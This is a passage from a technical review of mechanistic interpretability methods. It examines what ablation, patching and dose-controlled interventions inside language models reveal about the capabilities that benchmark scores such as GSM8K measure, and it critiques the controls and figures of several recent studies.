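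EAP-IG did best overall. On Llama 3.1, its model distance rounded to 0.00 for arithmetic and was 0.22 for the harder ARC questions, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every edge was not always better than the approximations. One likely reason is that Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples. Another is that the effect of patching one edge does not reliably predict the effect of patching many together.

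The model with a known circuit is a harder test because researchers can compare a method's scores with the true circuit. If we pick one edge from that circuit and one from outside it, the best method scores the true edge higher 81% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the method finds real structure but still makes errors.

For variables, MIB reports how often swaps produce the predicted answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 at the layer where each method worked best. The last row comes from an additional task about facts:

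| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer, colour questions | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 93% | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Position of the answer, easier ARC questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Carry in addition | 66% | 64% | 60% | 46% |
| Country a city is in | 61% | 61% | 55% | 53% |

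The answer's letter is easy to find because copying a whole vector from a late layer copies the answer with it. The answer's position is harder to isolate, and DAS has a clear advantage in doing so on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find meaningful units, were generally no better than ordinary neurons for this purpose.

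On arithmetic tasks, researchers can identify connections that reproduce Llama's preference for the right answer almost perfectly, but the best method for locating the carry succeeds only about two-thirds of the time. The model may represent the carry in a more complicated way, or it may add without using one.

Later in 2025, a competition based on MIB produced better scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two techniques helped find circuits: combining several methods, and discarding edges whose effects changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. For finding variables, a more flexible version of DAS raised the best result for a city's country from 64% to 79% on a private set of questions, but did not improve the result for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may be able to find almost any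 variable, including ones the model does not have.

Research from 2026 gives more reasons not to rely on a single score. The best performance ratio among the competition entries was 3.01, which is possible only if some circuits have a much larger lead than the full model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of one newer method's advantage on this measure came from overshooting the full model in this way. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested three circuits for the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. All three fully restored the behaviour when patched in, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when everything outside them was set to zero. They contained only 60% to 67% of the heads earlier researchers had identified.

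The worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) paired circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and compared their performance on held-out tests. In one set of comparisons, the worse circuit scored higher on a common measure of faithfulness in 15.9% of pairs from EAP and 24.4% of pairs from EAP-IG.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's work on causation to decide which claims an experiment can support. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question: what we see when we observe a variable, what happens when we set it, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question does not automatically answer the next kind.

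Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted missing words almost as well as before, so it apparently made little use of that information.

Applied to the methods above, the distinction gives roughly the following requirements:

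| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about X | A classifier can predict X from them | Whether the model uses the information |
| The component is needed | Altering it in clean runs breaks the behaviour | What the component contributes |
| The component is enough | Restoring it in altered runs brings the behaviour back | Whether restoring another component would also work |
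| The component carries variable X | Swaps give the answers that the proposed algorithm predicts | Whether the model normally uses the same route |
| The direction controls X | Adding more of it changes the output further | Whether it represents X in the model's own computation |

All of these findings apply only to the kinds of prompts that the researchers tested.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than this. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to classify 186 claims from 50 papers, and judged that 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers describe the result of a patching study as "the circuit" for a task. The percentage is uncertain, because seven language models that repeated the classification gave figures from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, and that the findings themselves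 may be sound.

They use the word "needed" more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda. In their view, noising supports a claim about the average over many prompts. To say that the model would have failed on one prompt without a component, a researcher must also specify what stays fixed when that component changes. This is easier for language models than for people, because a researcher can switch off the randomness in word choice and rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed.

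The effect of changing a capability is much harder to work out. Before we can work out how a model would have answered a GSM8K problem with weaker mathematical reasoning, we have to decide which of its activations or parameters would be different and which would stay the same.

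## What have interventions inside models shown about benchmarks?

To weaken a capability inside a model, researchers must first choose which parameters or activations to change. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to do this for benchmarks. They looked for the parameters behind ten abilities, disabled one ability at a time, and measured how much the scores on ten benchmarks fell.

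### Disabling ten abilities

Kim and colleagues based their list on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The list includes quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge recall, and semantic relationship comprehension (working out how the people or things in a passage are related). For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The quantitative questions are word problems that include some irrelevant numbers, and a knowledge question might ask for the capital of Australia.

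They used these questions to estimate how important each parameter is to each ability:

importance = |parameter × gradient|

The gradient is how much the model's error on the questions changes for each unit of change in the parameter. If a parameter is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.02, its importance is 0.01, which is roughly how much the error would change if the parameter were set to 0. To get the gradients, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the questions and then threw the copy away.

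They then set the most important 1.024% of the original model's feed-forward parameters to zero (about 58 million in Llama 3.1 8B). They had tried values from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose the smallest one that had a clear effect specific to the ability.

Finally, they ran the damaged model on the benchmarks and calculated an impact score:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

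Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a test with four options per question, and 0.60 after the damage. Guessing would give 0.25, so the impact is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.25) = 0.36, meaning the model lost 36% of what it scored above guessing. On a test with two options per question, the same fall would have an impact of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, because guessing would give 0.50. A negative impact means the model did better without the ability.

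### What the benchmarks depended on

Kim and colleagues profiled Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. These are Llama's impact scores, as percentages, on five of the ten benchmarks. LogiQA consists of questions about what follows from a short passage, NQ-Open of factual questions, and MBPP of tasks that require writing short Python programs.

| Ability disabled | GSM8K | LogiQA | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open | MBPP |
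|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 9.1 | −1.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Semantic relationships | 8.7 | −0.7 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Analogical reasoning | 8.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Deductive reasoning | 7.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Recall from the passage | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 6.0 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
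| Commonsense and causal reasoning | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Inductive reasoning | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 13.2 |
| Temporal reasoning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 12.2 |

GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships. Quantitative reasoning tied with spatial reasoning for sixth. This counts against treating a GSM8K score as a measure of mathematical reasoning, but it is consistent with Bean and colleagues' point that GSM8K problems also test reading comprehension.

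However, the differences are small. Llama originally solved 77.3% of the problems, so disabling knowledge recall lowered its score by about 7.1 points and disabling quantitative reasoning lowered it by about 4.6. The 2.4-point gap is about 32 of the test's 1,319 problems, and the paper gives no error margins.

Other benchmarks also had names that didn't match the abilities they depended on most. LogiQA depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. Disabling commonsense reasoning or semantic relationships hurt performance on CommonsenseQA less than disabling other abilities did. A logical deduction task from BIG-Bench matched its name better, since quantitative reasoning (6.9%) and deductive reasoning (6.8%) had the largest effects on it.

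On MBPP, the model lost between 9% and 13% of its score whichever ability Kim and colleagues disabled. They conclude that programming requires a broad range of abilities. But we would see the same pattern if zeroing any 58 million important parameters harmed programming about this much.

They also conclude that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, because a few of the impact scores are negative. According to the text, LogiQA accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points when they disabled knowledge recall, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning. The impact scores imply a smaller rise. LogiQA has four options, so even a perfect model would score only 75 points above guessing, and 1% of that is 0.75 points. On WinoGrande, the negative scores amount to less than a tenth of a point. Changes this small on either benchmark could easily be due to chance.

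### Checks on the method

Kim and colleagues checked the questions and the choice of parameters separately. To check the questions, they had ten volunteers, who were postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each read 50 and pick which of the ten abilities each question required. The volunteers chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% for individual abilities. So people agree about what the questions are meant to test. A model might still answer them without using the intended ability, and all 20,000 questions are multiple-choice, so some of the important parameters may deal with that format.

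The other check compared disabling feed-forward parameters with disabling parameters anywhere in the model, including the attention heads:

| Ability disabled | GSM8K, feed-forward only | GSM8K, all parameters | NQ-Open, feed-forward only | NQ-Open, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 77.3% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Recall from the passage | 73.5% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 1.6% |

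The paper illustrates the difference with a problem about how many minutes Charisma walks in 5 days if she walks for 5 minutes in every hour of an 8-hour working day. The intact model correctly answers 200. The model with feed-forward damage writes fluent sentences but multiplies the 480 minutes in a working day by 5 and eventually arrives at 12,000. The model with damage everywhere repeats the same few calculations and never answers.

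This is a good reason to leave the attention heads intact, because a model that can no longer write coherently will fail any test. But it does not show that the feed-forward damage is specific to an ability. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward parameters would be the obvious control, but the paper does not report one. The validation sections also do not report whether disabling quantitative reasoning lowers scores on the quantitative questions more than on the other nine sets.

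The figures in this table also disagree with the published impact scores. A fall from 77.3% to 74.2% on GSM8K is an impact of 4.0%, not the published 6.0%. For NQ-Open, a fall from 17.9% to 12.0% is an impact of 33%, not 8.8%. Kim and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the exact order of the abilities may be unreliable.

They report that the profiles are similar across the three models, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their formula gives high values even when profiles disagree. If two models depended on ten abilities to evenly spaced degrees, but in exactly opposite orders, the formula would still give them a similarity of about 0.64. This number is therefore not evidence that the three models have similar profiles, though they may.

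### Comparing a model with a causal model of the task

The impact score measures how much accuracy falls, but a competent model should also be unaffected when researchers remove something irrelevant. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) built a measure called CALM around both requirements in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They first write a causal model of the task that states which properties should determine the answer. Then they intervene on how the language model represents each property and check whether its predictions change as the causal model implies.

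The experiment tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, on 14 tasks about word meanings. In one task, the model fills the blank in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". The right answer, "device", depends on the relation between a thing and its category. It should not depend on the relations behind the other 13 tasks, such as the relation between a part and a whole.

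For each relation, the procedure is:

1. Train a probe, a small classifier that detects the relation from the model's activity at the blank.
2. Nudge that activity in the direction that makes the probe report that the relation is absent. No single number in it may move by more than 0.1.
3. Compare the model's top predictions before and after the nudge.

A fully competent model would change all its predictions when an intervention removes the relevant relation and none when it removes an irrelevant one. The competence score is a model's average agreement with this ideal over the 14 interventions. BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although their accuracy was nearly identical (31.0% and 30.9%). So two models can have the same score on a set of tests but respond differently when researchers intervene on what they represent.

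Davies and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 1/14 = 0.071, the score of a model whose predictions change completely whenever a relation is removed. Both models score well above it. However, a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14 = 0.93, because it would be right about all 13 irrelevant relations. The score therefore mostly measures stability, and both models did badly on that. BERT's 0.381 implies that, on average, only 33% to 41% of its predictions stayed the same when the researchers removed an irrelevant relation.

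One explanation, proposed by Davies and colleagues, is that the models rely on loose associations between words as well as on the right relation, which would also explain why small changes in wording can cause them to make mistakes. Another is that the nudges damage more than they are supposed to. The researchers avoided nudges of 0.3 because even random ones of that size did considerable harm, and they cite later work which found that every method of this kind has to balance thoroughness against side effects. The relations are also not fully independent, since knowing that something has leaves is a clue that it is a plant.

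The model that was more competent on a task also tended to be more accurate on it (a rank correlation of 0.51, p = 0.064), but this is weak evidence because there were only 14 tasks.

### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. They used 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

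Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most to each task (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons). They then tested those neurons on a different task. For example, while the model solved a logic problem, they might replace the activity of the neurons important for addition with those neurons' activity on the altered version of the problem.

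If the neurons came from another task in the same domain, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average. If they came from a different domain, it fell by 2.5 points:

| Domain the neurons came from | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
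| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Each domain serves as a control for the others, because the researchers always replaced the same number of important neurons. The pattern appeared in all six models. For social reasoning alone, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

This is much better evidence of selective damage than the impact scores, but the average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning. That domain has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words.

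The size of the fall also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. In Qwen2.5 32B, replacing the formal reasoning neurons' activity with values from the altered question lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Scores fell by 8.0 points when the activity was replaced with its average, and by 6.2 when it was set to zero. Values from the altered question push the model towards a particular wrong answer, so much of the larger fall comes from that push rather than from the loss of the neurons' normal activity. Scores in other domains fell much less, by 2.7, 0.6 and 0.7 points respectively.

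Han and colleagues also checked whether the neurons simply respond to vocabulary, since social questions mention people and physical questions mention materials. They compared how well different measures of similarity between tasks reproduce the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best measure of similar wording scored 0.39. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can handle the language tasks but few of the others, and found distinct neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning.

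These results show that disabling neurons important to arithmetic can leave social reasoning almost intact, which we would not expect if both relied entirely on the same neurons. But they don't rule out a single general capability behind all benchmark scores. Comparing 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 can only reveal neurons that behave differently on the two versions, so this method would miss any that do the same general job on every question, such as keeping track of the instructions. When the researchers replaced the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5 32B instead of the top 0.1%, the damage to other domains rose to 16.6 points, compared with 43.0 within the same domain, so the separation is clearest among the most specialised neurons.

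Han and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2025, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging, comparing a model's activity on two kinds of input to find units that respond selectively to language. Disabling these units harmed performance on language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used a similar approach in 20 models to find units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs. It disabled these units and, as a control, the least active ones. Disabling the selected units generally affected how well the models understood what a speaker means beyond the literal words, so the two social skills seem to rely on some of the same units.

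### An edit that harms arithmetic and spares logic

Most of Han and colleagues' tasks are short questions with one-word or one-number answers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested their intervention on standard benchmarks, including GSM8K. They edited a model to stop it from reciting its training data, and found that the edit also damaged its arithmetic.

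The edit relies on how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters. We can think of a block of parameters as a sum of many components. Changing some components makes the model worse at predicting almost any text, which suggests that they serve many purposes. Changing others makes little difference on average, perhaps because only a few passages depend on them. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components of OLMo-2 7B by this average sensitivity, using about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. In three layers, they kept the top-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total sensitivity and removed the rest.

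After the edit, the model recited only 3.4% of a set of passages that it had previously reproduced word for word. The table shows how its benchmark scores changed. The last column is for BalancedSubnet, an edit that other researchers designed to remove memorised text. BalancedSubnet left the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than this edit did.

| Test | Original model | Edited model | Rival edit |
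|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (true/false logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Computer science questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| TriviaQA, with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
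| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |

The model's GSM8K score fell by a third, but it became slightly better at evaluating logical expressions. It also got worse at recalling facts but could still find them in a text. The rival edit lowered the multi-step arithmetic score by only 2 points, which helps to rule out the explanation that any damage of this size hurts arithmetic. But that edit also hurt counting, so counting may be fragile under many kinds of damage. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen components would be a stronger control, but the paper does not report one.

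In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and the model has to work out the last two numbers before adding all three. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, including "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. In the Charisma problem, by contrast, the damaged Llama model multiplied correctly but chose the wrong numbers to multiply. Two models can lose marks on GSM8K for different reasons, and the score alone would not distinguish those reasons.

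Merullo and colleagues suggest two reasons why arithmetic might get worse along with memory. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Their results do not show which explanation is right. The first would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that GSM8K depends on knowledge recall, but that study used a different model and its ranking is not very reliable.

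An important strength of this study is that the researchers chose what to remove without using any mathematics benchmark. They ranked the components on ordinary text and chose the layers by how well the edit suppressed memorised passages, so they had not searched for the damage to GSM8K performance. However, they report these benchmark results for only one model.

### Removing layers

Several groups have used a cruder intervention, removing whole layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found early evidence that a model's later layers matter more for reasoning than for answering questions about facts. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the most critical layers lowered mathematics scores by 60% to 80%, while the largest fall on TriviaQA was 10% to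 30%. The same layers mattered for mathematics in each base model and in three versions of it that had each received a different kind of further training.

Answer length might partly explain why removing a layer hurts mathematics scores more than TriviaQA scores. TriviaQA answers are short, whereas a mathematics problem usually requires the model to write several steps, any of which can go wrong. Consistent with this, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain layers severely damaged scores on GSM8K and a programming benchmark but had much less effect on a summarisation benchmark with single-sentence summaries. But answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because models also became worse at simple arithmetic when they wrote nothing and the researchers only checked which answer had the highest probability.

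The format of a benchmark still seems to affect how far scores fall. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. More layers mattered for MathQA than for HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, but removing an early layer lowered MathQA accuracy by at most 6 points. Multiple-choice scores have less room to fall because a model that has lost the ability altogether can still guess some answers correctly.

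### Removing a single head can break almost everything

The layer studies compare mathematics with one or two other tests, and this can make general damage look selective. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed individual attention heads and measured the effect on more than a dozen tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. These are its scores after the removal of either of two heads in its second layer:

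| Test | Intact model | Without head 29 | Without head 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 30.0% | 31.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 23.2% | 67.8% |

Without head 29, the model fails every benchmark in the table, so this is clearly not a mathematics head. Without head 31, the model keeps its general knowledge but can no longer do mathematics, write programs, answer science questions or choose a sensible ending for an everyday story. A researcher who tested only GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) could mistake head 31 for a mathematics head.

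*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found something similar among individual neurons. Disabling a small set of "keystone" neurons reduced scores to zero on all four of its benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics in English, mathematics in other languages, and programming. Its controls are unusually thorough:

- Disabling neurons at random in Llama 3.1 8B had the same effect only when the number approached 10% of all neurons.
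- Disabling the neurons with the largest parameters lowered the scores but did not reduce them all to zero.
- Replacing each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same part of the same layer also reduced all the scores to zero, so the collapse was not a side effect of setting neurons to zero.

These controls establish that the keystone neurons are unusually important, and the results on the four benchmarks show that this importance isn't limited to one subject. GSM8K scores depend on these neurons as a general requirement, like the ability to read English, and not as a specifically mathematical skill.

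Researchers can train an edit to have a selective effect instead of searching for a component that already has one. *SCALPEL* (2026) did this for 24 tasks in Llama 3.2 1B. The edit for translation lowered translation accuracy from 82.5% to 57.5%, while the average score for overall capability rose slightly, from 0.497 to 0.513. The edit for language generation did more general harm, lowering the overall score to 0.415, and the edit for spatial reasoning did not work. A successful edit shows that a model can lose one skill and keep others. It does not show that the model normally keeps that skill in a separate place, because the edit was trained to produce a selective effect.

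### How the studies compare

The four studies described in most detail differ in how directly they link a component to a test score:

| Study | Did the researchers find the component using different tasks? | Was the damage selective? | Did they restore the function? | Did the result repeat in other models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, generated questions | Weakly, and without a random control | No | Unclear for three models |
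| Davies and colleagues | No, other prompts from the same tasks | Weakly, as irrelevant relations also mattered | No | Yes, in two small models |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, other tasks in the same domain | Yes, about ten times more damage within a domain | No | Yes, in six models |
| Merullo and colleagues | Yes, ordinary text and memorised passages | Yes, arithmetic and recall fell while logic held up | No | Benchmark results for one model only |

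Finding the component on tasks other than GSM8K matters because a search on GSM8K could pick out anything that affects the score, including how the model lays out its answer. The layer studies are weaker in this respect because they identify the critical layers by their effect on the mathematics benchmarks.

None of the four studies tried denoising, which means putting the component's normal activity back into a failing run. Han and colleagues could do this with their existing question pairs by running the model on 86 + 16, inserting the selected neurons' activity from 86 + 15, and checking whether the model answers 101. If it did, the neurons would be enough to carry the difference between the two problems, as well as necessary for a correct answer.

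The most selective and most widely repeated result also comes from tasks that do not appear on leaderboards. Researchers could test its relevance to benchmarks with fairly little effort by running GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag on the same six models, first with the formal reasoning neurons disabled and then with random neurons from the same layers disabled. If only the GSM8K score fell, and only when the formal reasoning neurons were disabled, that would mean the score depends on something these models also use for short sums and logic puzzles.

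## Does damaging a component show that a capability caused the score?

Even the cleanest possible result from the experiment with the formal reasoning neurons, in all six models, would show only that the neurons are a cause of the GSM8K scores. It would not establish that a capability is a cause, because the neurons might do something other than formal reasoning, the damage might have had side effects, and other models might work differently.

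### What should we call the component?

Kim and colleagues called a set of parameters "deductive reasoning" because those parameters mattered for questions that another language model had written to test deductive reasoning. Whether the name is accurate therefore depends on whether the questions test deductive reasoning. Kim and colleagues wanted to find out whether tests measure what their names suggest, but the same doubt applies to their own questions. Their volunteers confirmed that the questions have face validity, meaning that they look right to readers, but GSM8K has face validity too.

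*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a medical example of a wrongly named neuron. A model seems to base a decision on a neuron for lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. The paper proposes naming the neuron repeatedly, using many resampled versions of the data, and reporting a set of plausible names with a statistical guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Resampling won't help if every version of the data has the same flaw.

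Changing the form of the questions is a more direct way to test whether neurons merely respond to digits. If they do, they should matter for "132 − 129 =" but not for arithmetic problems written out in words. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in the two formats draw on the same neurons, so these neurons do not merely respond to digits.

"Formal reasoning" could still be the wrong description of what these neurons do. Han and colleagues note that the brain network for formal reasoning is active in many kinds of demanding task, so the neurons in language models may handle demanding tasks in general. The models' similar accuracy in all four domains (81% to 85%) is evidence against this. Alternatively, the neurons might hold intermediate results, which sums, logic puzzles and short programs all require.

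*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which damage can show, from causal role. An interchange intervention can test a proposed role. For example, to test whether some neurons hold intermediate results, we could run a model on 3 × 4 + 5 and replace those neurons' activity with their activity from 3 × 6 + 5. If they hold intermediate results, the answer should change from 17 to 23. If they only register that the problem is mathematical, the answer should stay at 17, because both problems are mathematical.

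A name that passes this kind of test is much better supported than one taken from the title of a question set. It will usually also be narrower, such as "holds the product" rather than "mathematical reasoning".

### Did the damage break something more basic?

Researchers usually try to rule out harm to something basic, such as fluency or answer format, by damaging the same number of randomly chosen components, but this may do less harm to the model overall. Suppose that disabling 1,000 selected neurons makes a model 10% worse at predicting ordinary text, while disabling 1,000 random ones makes it 1% worse. If the GSM8K score falls only when the selected neurons are disabled, the reason may be that those neurons matter more to the model's performance in general.

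*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) runs into this problem. It removes parameters from language models and measures how well the models' activity then predicts human brain activity. Removing a core set of parameters made the models drastically worse at predicting text, so the loss of brain prediction could be part of a general collapse. A random control made this less likely but didn't rule it out. The paper proposes two further controls:

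- Remove the parameters in increasing amounts and compare how fast the different effects grow.
- Remove different sets of parameters that do equal harm to text prediction.

In the example above, we would keep disabling random neurons until the model was also 10% worse at predicting text, then compare GSM8K scores. Merullo and colleagues' comparison with a rival edit came close to this.

The same control can show that damage is specific to the chosen components in one model but not in another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attention heads by the part they seem to play in logic problems, such as retrieving facts, and disables between 8 and 64 of them. In Qwen3, this reduced accuracy much more than disabling heads outside these groups. In Mistral, accuracy fell severely in both cases. Without the control, a researcher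 could have reported that the chosen heads in Mistral were also specific to logic.

Even when general harm is equal, mathematics might be more fragile than other skills. To rule this out, researchers need to show that damage elsewhere harms another skill more than mathematics. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation. Han and colleagues found one between language and physical reasoning when they read the models' output. After damage to the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. After damage to the physical reasoning neurons, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

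*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test on a network that fills in number puzzles. The test uses boards on which two cells each have only one possible digit, and disables the neurons associated with one of them. Over 1,000 boards, the probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59 on average, and its logit fell by 11.4. The right digit's logit in the other cell rose by 0.66. Both measurements come from a single run of the damaged network, so general harm cannot explain the difference.

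A similar test for GSM8K would put a word problem and a factual question in the same prompt. The results would be harder to interpret, because the model writes one answer after the other, and a garbled first answer could cause errors in the second.

### Is the damaged network in a state it never normally enters?

An unnatural intervention, such as shutting every ice cream shop in a city, can still reveal a cause. But deleting a component often gives the rest of the model a value it doesn't normally receive, which can itself do damage.

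Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how far from neutral a deletion can be. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail, and asked for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues put every intervention on such a neuron on a single scale. For a true statement, it is

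dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value on the false statement − value on the true statement)

Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so the midpoint is 7:

| What the researcher does | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the neuron alone | 10 | +1 |
| Sets it to the midpoint | 7 | 0 |
| Sets it to its average over many prompts, here 5 | 5 | −0.67 |
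| Uses its value on the false statement | 4 | −1 |
| Sets it to zero | 0 | −2.33 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes its information about whether the statement is true. Setting it to zero pushes the model towards "false" more than twice as strongly as a false statement would. The size of this push also varies from prompt to prompt, so a researcher who sets a neuron to zero throughout a benchmark applies a different intervention to each question.

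Natural values lie between −1 and +1 on this scale, and Ahmad and colleagues limit their main conclusions to that range. Testing several doses within it gives better evidence than a single deletion. If the GSM8K score falls steadily as the dose moves away from +1, the neuron probably matters in normal use. If the score stays level down to −1 and drops sharply below it, the more likely cause is that the intervention put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

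### When the rest of the network compensates

The effect of damage can also understate a component's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct next token's logit when the head is disabled. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to that logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model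 did better without the head.

Part of this is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final vector by a number that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains is amplified:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

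S and S′ are the normalisation divisors before and after the damage. Suppose the old logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a drop of about 2% in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Other self-repair comes from components that normally work against the answer. In the task about Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress the name the model is about to predict. When researchers disable the heads that promote "Mary", these two heads suppress that name less, which offsets part of the damage.

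Ahmad and colleagues think that this explains most self-repair. They call such components counterweights and describe them with a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A counterweight has a negative slope because it subtracts more from the right answer's lead as the dose rises. Suppose the main neuron normally adds 5 to the lead and a counterweight subtracts 2, so the lead is 3. At a dose of 0, neither contributes anything, and the lead falls to 0. Because the lead fell by 3, the neuron seems to add only 3 points when it was adding 5, even though no other component has taken over its job.

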